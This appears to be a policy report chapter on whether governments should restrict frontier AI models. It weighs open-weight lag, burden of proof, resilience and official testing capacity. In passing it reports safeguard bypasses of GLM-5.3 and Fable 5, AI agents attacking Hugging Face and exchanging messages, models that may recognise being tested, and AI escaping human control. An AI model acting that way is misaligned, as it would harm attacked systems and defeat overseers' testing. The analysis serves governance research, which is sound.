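Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concludes that the model significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users, though it could also help defenders. Anthropic has a commercial reason to criticise a free competitor, but its basic point about open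 weights would hold even if the safeguards had been better, because users could have removed them.

Once an open-weight model has been released, a developer with a similar closed model can argue that weak safeguards on its own product would add little risk. That may be correct, and it is a good reason to be especially strict when examining the first open-weight model at each new capability level. Allowing that release also makes it harder to justify restricting later models. For that decision, total risk is more informative than a comparison with the latest open model.

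Nobody currently examines most open models that closely. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools. Developers are therefore using poorly tested models as their baselines.

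### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open models limits how long any restriction on closed models can keep a capability scarce. The latest general estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an earlier general estimate. For hacking, the most recent estimate is longer, at six to seven months. It comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used an Epoch AI index on which GLM-5.3 was the leading open model in October.

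| Source | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. The estimates also depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, and fell further behind while people waited for the next open model.

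For a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks, the best current estimate of the lag is six to seven months, but it could be shorter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by its own account GLM-5.3 had similar abilities when it came out in August, less than five months later. UK AISI had already found that the gap was narrowing from its 2025 range of six to ten months. It also found that open models were cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, so an open model can add to the risk without being more capable than a closed one.

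All of these estimates start from the day a closed model became available, but the developer may have had a model with the same abilities internally for months before that. Keeping a model unreleased does not stop rivals from working on their own, though it might slow down those who train on its answers.

### What defenders can do with a head start

Anthropic intended Project Glasswing to give defenders this time. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April after it got access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

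But a head start protects people only once the fixes are installed. If owners of vulnerable systems install a fix on 10% of the remaining systems each month, 47% will have it after six months. At 2% a month, which might be the rate for hospitals with old equipment, only 11% will.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Anthropic had already found in June that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Delivering updates faster might therefore protect users more than delaying a model by another month.

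Delaying a model gives defenders no head start if equally capable models are already on sale. Even when the model has no equal, defenders get a head start only if they can use it during the delay. The June order stopped Glasswing partners from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, about 8% of a six-month lead. They could presumably still use Mythos Preview, a weaker model that the order did not cover, while Z.ai and others kept working.

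Staged access avoids some of this loss, but the people who choose the first group can easily leave out someone who needs the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced wider access and a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain with little money. Defenders without access may turn to open models. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thought this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week.

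They are describing different defenders. A software maker like Mozilla can find and fix flaws in its own software, so it benefits from getting a powerful model early. A hospital mostly installs fixes that others have written, so it benefits if attackers get the model late. It would be best for both to give the model first to those who write the fixes, then widen access as the fixes reach everyone else. The government moved towards this when it restored access to Mythos 5 for a first group of American organisations. Anthropic's foreign partners had to keep waiting, even though much of the software they maintain also runs on American computers.

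## Who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is incomplete?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department had not shown that Fable 5 was dangerous, and Anthropic could not show that nobody would ever find a universal jailbreak. When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. Fable 5 should therefore have gone offline if Anthropic had the burden and stayed online if the government did.

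How much proof the rules require also matters. Officials reportedly wanted Anthropic at first to show that its safeguards would stop every attacker. No developer can show that, though it may be able to show that its safeguards stop most attackers.

Some people think developers should have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and drugs do. Others think the government should have to prove that a model is dangerous before restricting it. A compromise is to let the burden depend on how large and irreversible the harm could be.

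### Approval before release

Under "approval regulation", a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted its evidence of safety. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how this could work for training a frontier model, publishing its weights and selling access to it. It draws on three American regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies that the manufacturer can build copies of it. The Food and Drug Administration takes a drug through several stages of research and keeps monitoring it after approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI developer would similarly have to make its first argument for safety before development began.

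Mark and Scher's main reason is timing. Governments usually regulate after a disaster. The United States, for example, created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher think such a response may come too late for an AI system that has escaped human control.

Thalidomide shows what a regulator can achieve when the company bears the burden of proof. In 1960 an American firm applied to sell the drug as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, did not know that it caused birth defects, but she thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more until doctors in Germany and Australia discovered the harm in late 1961. If Kelsey had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, it would have gone on sale.

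But aircraft and drugs are easier to test than frontier models. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, and they know roughly what weather it will face. A model's testers have to anticipate attackers who change their methods, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Approval can also be slow. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by about six or seven months, so a regulator that took even a year over each model would often be deciding about abilities already available in models that anyone could download.

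Amodei wants regulation like the FAA's, but his essay leaves unclear who bears the burden of proof. He writes that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden on the developer. But under the specific measures he lists, the government could block a model after determining that its risks were unacceptable, which puts the burden on officials. A model with inconclusive test results would be blocked under the first approach but not the second.

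American courts might also assign the burden differently depending on what the government restricted. Mark and Scher expect them to tolerate an approval system for releasing models. But courts would presume that classifying AI research violated the constitutional protection of free speech unless the government showed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat.

### Proof of danger before restriction

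In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects this and similar statements. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risks. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took the milder view that if policymakers wanted a "highly committal policy", the risks used to justify it should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

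The British government took a similar approach in 2022, when it told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". The release of ChatGPT later that year made many people doubt that this was enough (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to monitor the risks, but still did not regulate the development of frontier models.

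The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the most careful argument for this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think a restriction needs stronger justification the more of these features it has: it responds to anticipated harm, it burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The June order had all three. Officials feared attacks that had not happened, the order burdened Anthropic and its customers, and Lutnick imposed it by letter. A law requiring tests of every frontier model would still be precautionary, but legislators would have debated it.

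Kapoor and Narayanan also point to past mistakes. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

If restricting a model requires proof of danger, its developer can avoid restriction by not looking for dangers. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Companies also choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A good record can also mislead people about the risk of rare disasters. The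 space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more evidence in order to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same happening with AI. They criticise Bommasani's article for leaving out the industry affiliations of five of its authors. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong. The newsletter Transformer makes the more direct criticism that calls for evidence-based policy often imply leaving catastrophic risks alone until we know more about them.

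### Rules that produce evidence

In their report, Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped write the report, so people who disagree about the burden of proof can evidently agree on the problem.

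Casper and colleagues propose a partial solution. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with a model, from process rules, which govern how the developer works. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to list ingredients is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requiring developers to register their models, assess the risks and report incidents would produce better evidence.

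One objection to process rules, such as transparency and auditing requirements, is that the information they produce will lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues have a good answer, which is that if this happens, it will be because the evidence persuaded legislators. The two camps are closer here than their rhetoric suggests, since Kapoor and Narayanan also support such requirements. However, process rules don't settle what an official should do about a model due for release within days.

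### When more is at stake

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle, which would forbid an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that they give no guidance, because precautions create risks too. For example, withholding a drug can kill patients. Withholding an AI model can leave software flaws unrepaired, so a government that took the principle literally could neither allow the model's release nor restrict it.

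Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes. If an outcome would be terrible and nobody can say how likely it is, he thinks governments may act without proof, provided they consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

Amodei would shift the burden as evidence accumulates. In 2023 and 2024 the form of the risks was unclear, so Anthropic supported little more than transparency. He now thinks the cyber risks are clear enough to justify binding rules, and that stricter rules may follow if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft. The evidence about hacking changed a great deal when Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

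### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how the burden could depend on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that a model causes a disaster, *H* the size of the harm, *r* the share of that chance that a restriction would remove, and *C* the cost of restricting. The restriction prevents *r* × *p* × *H* of expected harm, so it is worthwhile if

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *H*)

Suppose a restriction costs $3 billion and would halve the probability *p* of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The restriction is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.6%. If attackers could mostly switch to other models, so that the restriction removed only a tenth of the risk, *p* would have to be above 3%.

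| | *C* | *H* | *r* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3bn | $1tn | one half | 0.6% |
| Attackers have other models | $3bn | $1tn | one tenth | 3% |
| Brief delay | $0.3bn | $1tn | one tenth | 0.3% |
| Larger catastrophe | $3bn | $10tn | one half | 0.06% |
| Serious accident | $3bn | $10bn | one half | 60% |

An official would have to show that the serious accident was more likely than not to happen. A developer would have to show that the chance of the larger catastrophe was below about one in 1,700, which nobody can do with current tests. The same rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the government when the harm is moderate and, in effect, on the developer when it is enormous.

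This makes the rule easy to abuse. An official who wants to restrict a model can imagine a disaster so large that almost any probability justifies the restriction. Officials should therefore have to provide evidence for the size of the harm (*H*) as well as its probability (*p*), including a plausible account of how the model would lead to harm on that scale.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows *p*, and the best guess may be an average of very different possibilities. Suppose officials think there is an 80% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The average is 1.08%, which is above the 0.6% in the starting case, so the restriction is worth about $2.4 billion on balance, even though there is an 80% chance that it will turn out to have been unnecessary. If the government had to prove that *p* was probably above 0.6%, it could not justify the restriction.

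Officials who allow a release are making a judgement about the probability of catastrophe, even if they refuse to give a number. If they accept the other figures in the starting case, they are acting as if *p* were below 0.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to learn from. They are right that such estimates are unreliable, but officials must still decide whether to allow the release.

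The rule also treats the decision as final, although officials could learn more before making it. Suppose that another month of testing would show whether *p* was 0.1% or 5%, and that the delay would cost $0.3 billion. Testing first, then restricting the model only if it turned out to be dangerous, would be worth $4.1 billion on average, compared with $2.4 billion for restricting it immediately. This advantage disappears if officials learn nothing from the extra month, which is a real possibility given how hard it has become to test models reliably.

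People also learn from releases. Amazon found its bypass of Fable 5 after the launch, and users discover benefits that testers didn't think of. If the developer can withdraw a model before much harm occurs, a limited release may be the best test available. An open-weight release can't be undone, so the same reasoning supports waiting longer, since an unnecessary delay would last only a few months.

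Sunstein has pointed out that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. Patients may die while a useful model is unavailable, and customers who have rebuilt their software around a rival's model may not switch back.

Finally, the rule weighs total gains against total losses regardless of who bears them. Users and shareholders bear most of the losses from a restriction, while outsiders bear most of the harm from a disaster. Officials also have their own incentives. They will be blamed if they approve a model that causes a catastrophe, but hardly anyone will notice if their refusal delays a cure by two years. Critics of the FDA have long argued that this imbalance makes it too cautious. Officials who want to please a large employer or win a technological race with China may instead be too permissive.

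### What did the June suspension cost?

The suspension of Fable 5 offers a rare chance to measure *C*. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before it went offline, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model, but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were accepted within seven days.

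Having Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may have been zero. The programmers did not slow down without it either, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Most switched to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 came back, they used it for only 27% of the work they did with Claude, compared with 82% in its first three days.

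This is good evidence that the suspension did not disrupt ordinary programming much, but weaker evidence that Fable 5 was no better. In a sample of pull requests, programmers had approved 95% themselves, and more than 90% had gone through even before Fable 5 existed, so a better model could hardly raise the figure. The measure also does not count extra hours of work, and three days is not long to learn what a new model can do.

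Hua's result applies to people who lost the best model and kept one nearly as good. Losing every frontier model at once would presumably have harmed them far more. Good substitutes also help attackers. If Opus 4.8 can do almost everything that programmers want from Fable 5, it may also do much of what a criminal wants, so *r* falls along with *C*. Halving both leaves the required probability under the rule unchanged. Restrictions are worth having only on models that attackers cannot easily replace, and honest users may miss those models most.

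Evidence of other losses is thinner. MarketScale's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* reports that companies in finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure lost without warning tools they had built into their daily operations, but it does not estimate the damage. The forecasting company FutureSearch raised its pessimistic forecast of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion to about $720 billion because the controls were lifted, while its middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's estimates, and Anthropic still went public in November.

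Some customers may also have moved to Chinese models. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 a day after Fable 5 went offline, and its founder advertised the model's openness while calling the American restrictions "deeply regrettable". Shen (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the suspension led businesses around the world to reconsider their dependence on American technology, but gives no figures for how many switched. Hua's data cannot show this number, because they identify a model by a line that Anthropic's coding tool adds. A suspension of less than three weeks is also too short to show whether repeated restrictions would drive laboratories abroad.

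The harm to cyber defence could have been the most serious, and nobody seems to have measured it. No published count exists of the flaws that Project Glasswing's partners would have repaired with Mythos 5 during the suspension. To help measure the harm from the next restriction, officials could ask such partners to record the flaws they find each week, before and after it.

### Would it be better to prepare for the harm?

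Besides restricting models, governments can reduce the risk by building resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued early on that governments had concentrated on controlling models and should also help society adapt to them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and write that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do, but accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

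In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction depends on a single barrier, which disappears once a rival publishes a comparable model. A hospital with well-defended computers is safer whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. For cybersecurity, they recommend paying people to report flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would be useful even if fears about AI were exaggerated, so they need much less proof than a restriction does.

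They also argue that society has coped with similar changes before. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws far faster than people could, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because the older tools mostly found places where a program crashed, and a person still had to work out an attack. Mythos Preview could build the attack as well.

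The main reply is that resilience takes years to build. Defenders who hurry can also cause damage. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) relays a report that bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". Building resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive branch can impose a restriction by itself.

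Suppose the chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1% a year, and better defences will bring it down steadily to 0.2% over four years. The total risk over the four years is about 2.4%. A restriction that removed all of the risk for the first six months, until open-weight models caught up, would cut the total by about half a percentage point. Building the same defences in two years instead of four would cut it by 0.8 points. In this invented example, faster defences reduce the risk more, but only if somebody can deliver them in half the time. The restriction works immediately, when the risk is highest, and a government could do both.

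Resilience is less promising against a model that acts on its own. Mark and Scher doubt that any society could adapt to a system more intelligent than the people defending against it. If they are right, better-defended hospitals would help against today's criminals but would not remove the need to control the most capable future models.

Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who favours restrictions to specify where they would stop, for example whether they would also ban open-weight models or limit where AI researchers may travel. That is a fair demand, and a government that restricts a model to gain time should also specify how it will use that time. In June one official's reason for keeping Fable 5 offline was to harden the government's own systems, but when the controls ended, officials did not say publicly how much they had hardened them.

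## Can a government know enough to overrule a developer?

An official who wants to restrict a model has to estimate how dangerous it is and how much a restriction would help. A government without testers of its own can only choose whom to believe: the developer, who wants to sell the model, or whoever has complained about it. Official technical capacity is what lets a government test a model and judge the results itself. It has six parts:

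- Early access to the model, with its safeguards on and off. Testers need the unguarded version to find out what the model can do, and the guarded one to find out what the public could get from it.
- Skilled staff. Claude Mythos Preview found its attack on weakened AES only because its tester knew to keep pushing.
- Computing power. The attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 in model use, and that was one experiment on one model.
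- Secure facilities, because testers handle working attacks and sometimes a copy of the model itself.
- Threat intelligence, meaning knowledge of what hostile states and criminals are trying to do and can already do.
- The right to publish. Outsiders cannot correct a mistake they never see.

### What three governments have

The Department of Commerce set up CAISI in June 2025 to replace the US AI Safety Institute, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. This autumn the department renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The UK AISI reported in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 people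 that year, but they also handled research policy and support for industry. The Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Small, with no permanent director | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | More than 125 in all (2025) |
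| Legal standing | Created by the Commerce Secretary; cannot demand a model | Part of a ministry; cannot demand a model | Can demand access under the AI Act |
| Recent output | New testing agreements in May; few public results since June | Tests of unreleased models; public reports on hacking, open models and monitoring | A code of practice for developers; enforcement since August |

The ordinary pay scale for American civil servants stops at just under $200,000 a year. At that salary, $10 million would pay 50 people and leave nothing for computers, offices or pensions.

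But the US government knows more than CAISI's budget suggests. A task force called TRAINS lets CAISI draw on experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Some of these experts can answer questions that a developer cannot. For example, an AI company may not lawfully hold secret nuclear weapon designs, so only officials can tell whether a model's answer comes close to one.

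CAISI also has partners outside government. On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). In October the company Scale published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISI. DualChem should help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

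Britain has a well-funded testing body but no power to act on its findings. The United States forced two models offline with a much smaller testing body. The EU has the clearest legal right to look inside a model, but has had little time to show how well it can use that right.

### The classified cyber benchmark

The executive order of 2 June put other agencies in charge of the most sensitive tests. The Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, must build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks used to score and compare models. The three agencies only have to consult NIST, CAISI's parent institute.

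A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials then assess the model's cyber abilities. The NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, then decides whether the model passes a classified threshold. If it does, the voluntary review of up to 30 days can begin.

The order's threshold determines which models officials examine, but the order sets no limit on how dangerous a covered model may be at release. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order also doesn't say what happens if the 30 days run out while officials are still testing or still disagree with the developer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Thirty days is not long, since two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to check a single attack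 on AES.

Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from training models on them. OpenAI had to build a new test for GPT-6 Astra because it feared the answers to ExploitBench had leaked. But Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their model qualifies, and that nobody outside government can comment on the criteria. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors.

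People briefed on the unpublished August framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". It calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible. Testers learn more about the public version from a nearly finished model, but the developer has less time to fix problems. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a review just before release would have missed them.

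The three agencies are not equally strong. According to the Brennan Center, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the current administration. The Center also thinks the Treasury knows bank security well but lacks the expertise to lead on AI. By June, CISA was preparing to hire again, according to *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026). For now, the NSA probably has to supply most of the technical judgement. It is very good at hacking, but biological weapons are not its field, and the benchmark does not cover them.

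### What did officials know on 12 June that Anthropic did not?

To overrule a developer, a government has to know something that would change the developer's conclusion, but it doesn't have to know the model better than the developer does. Suppose Anthropic is right that a bypass reveals only minor, well-known flaws, but the NSA knows that 40 hospitals still run the affected software and that a criminal gang is probing them. Officials could then have good reason to restrict Fable 5 for a few weeks, even if Anthropic had made no mistake about the model.

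The table shows who usually knows more about each part of the problem and what information officials are known to have had when Lutnick sent his letter.

| Subject | Who usually knows more | What officials had on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' plans and abilities | Officials | Perhaps a suspicion about a China-linked group |
| Weak points in networks and infrastructure | Officials | Concern that government systems were not yet "hardened" |
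| Results across companies | Officials, if several developers give them access | A general view that no other model matched Mythos |
| What the model can do | The developer | Anthropic's own warnings and Amazon's report |
| Who uses the model, and for what | The developer | Nothing that has become public |
| How far the safeguards fail | The developer | Amazon's report, and the NSA's reading of it |

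The decision on the bypass therefore seems to have rested mostly on what another company had found. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied this at a congressional hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation" of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress pressed him on whether BIS had done that analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global (2026)). Kessler gave no date for any CAISI evaluation of the bypass, so his answer does not show that anyone had run one before the letter went out.

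He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, and argued that none was required. Letters of this kind do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary export licence applications. That may be legally correct, but an interagency review is one of the few ways to combine what different parts of a government know. Officials did consult the NSA, and several senior people joined the calls with Amodei. Nobody has reported that the Energy Department's scientists contributed to the decision.

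Officials could reasonably start from a competitor's report, just as food inspectors follow up complaints, and Amazon had done real technical work. But it matters how they checked the report. They were best placed to compare models across companies, because CAISI had testing agreements with most of the leading American developers, and people could already buy or download the other models that Anthropic used in its retest. CAISI's staff could have tried Amazon's prompts on a few of those models that afternoon, but no results from such a test have been made public.

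### How good does an official test have to be?

Suppose that 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and that officials have a test that flags 80% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. The test will flag 4 of the 5 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones, so only about 30% of the models it flags will be dangerous.

More generally, let *b* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models the test catches, and *f* the share of safe models it flags:

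share of alarms that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A more skilled team might catch 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flag only 2% of safe ones. About 71% of the models it flagged would be dangerous.

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Alarms that are right | Dangerous models missed, per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 1 |
| 95% | 10% | 33% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 2% | 68% | 1 |
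| 95% | 2% | 71% | 0.25 |

The alarms become more reliable almost entirely because testers flag fewer safe models. Catching more dangerous models matters too, because fewer get through. To avoid false alarms, testers need enough experience to judge whether weaker models can do the same thing and whether an attack would work on a real target.

Officials who overrule a developer face worse odds, because the developer has already tested the model. Suppose the developer honestly uses the weaker test, and officials look only at models that pass. Of every 100 models, 1 dangerous one and 85.5 safe ones pass, so only about 1.2% of the models officials see are dangerous. If officials then use an equally weak test whose mistakes are unrelated to the developer's, fewer than 9% of the models they flag will be dangerous. Even if the skilled team does the testing, only 36% of the models it flags will be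 dangerous.

Nobody knows the true share of dangerous models, and a developer with a reason to go ahead may screen less carefully than these figures assume. A credible tip also makes an alarm more likely to be right. If 30% of the models that other companies complain about were dangerous, the weaker test's alarms about them would be right 77% of the time. Even a 36% chance of danger might easily justify two more weeks of testing, though it would be a poor basis for a long recall.

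### What weakens official testers

CAISI and the UK AISI can test only what developers let them test. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that national institutes often get more limited access than a company's own testers, and proposes weighting each hour of testing by the tester's access. An hour with full access to the model's internals would count as 1, and an hour through the public interface as 0.2. With these weights, which Mehta calls placeholders, officials would need 1,000 hours through the public interface to match 200 hours by developer staff with full access, before any adjustment for the officials' independence.

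After the June order, Anthropic promised government testers staff and computing power and agreed to share its threat intelligence reports before publication. This help will improve the tests, but testers who use a company's computers and rely on its engineers may find it awkward to condemn its product. In the United States, companies now depend on the government too. Kessler told Congress that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. The UK AISI is not backed by such a threat and has to stay useful to developers.

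Pay is the second weakness. Frontier developers can offer experienced researchers several times the top civil service salary, and a tester who hopes to work for one later has a reason to judge its models leniently. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs CAISI.

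Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the move could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports on a bill that would establish CAISI in law, which would at least make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to abolish the centre.

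Secrecy makes the other weaknesses harder to see. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. His letter argued that public findings help other researchers, and mentioned the security flaws that CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). ABC News reported in November that CAISI had still not resumed publishing.

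Officials have good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but they could still publish how many attempts they made, which other models they tried and how the results compared. Outsiders, including the people who lost access to Fable 5, cannot criticise CAISI's tests of it the way they could criticise its reports on DeepSeek, which were public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators could supply some of the expertise that governments lack. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights.

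OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November and described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. If a delay meant that a report on a model's safeguards came out a month after the model, officials could use it to support a recall but not to stop the release.

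These arrangements improve on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when its team had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. An evaluator on site every week might notice agents exchanging messages in May, instead of working out what happened in August. Being at both companies might also help METR recognise a problem at one that it has already seen at the other, if its agreements allow it to use what it has learned.

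Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it is doing, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and have no power to order changes.

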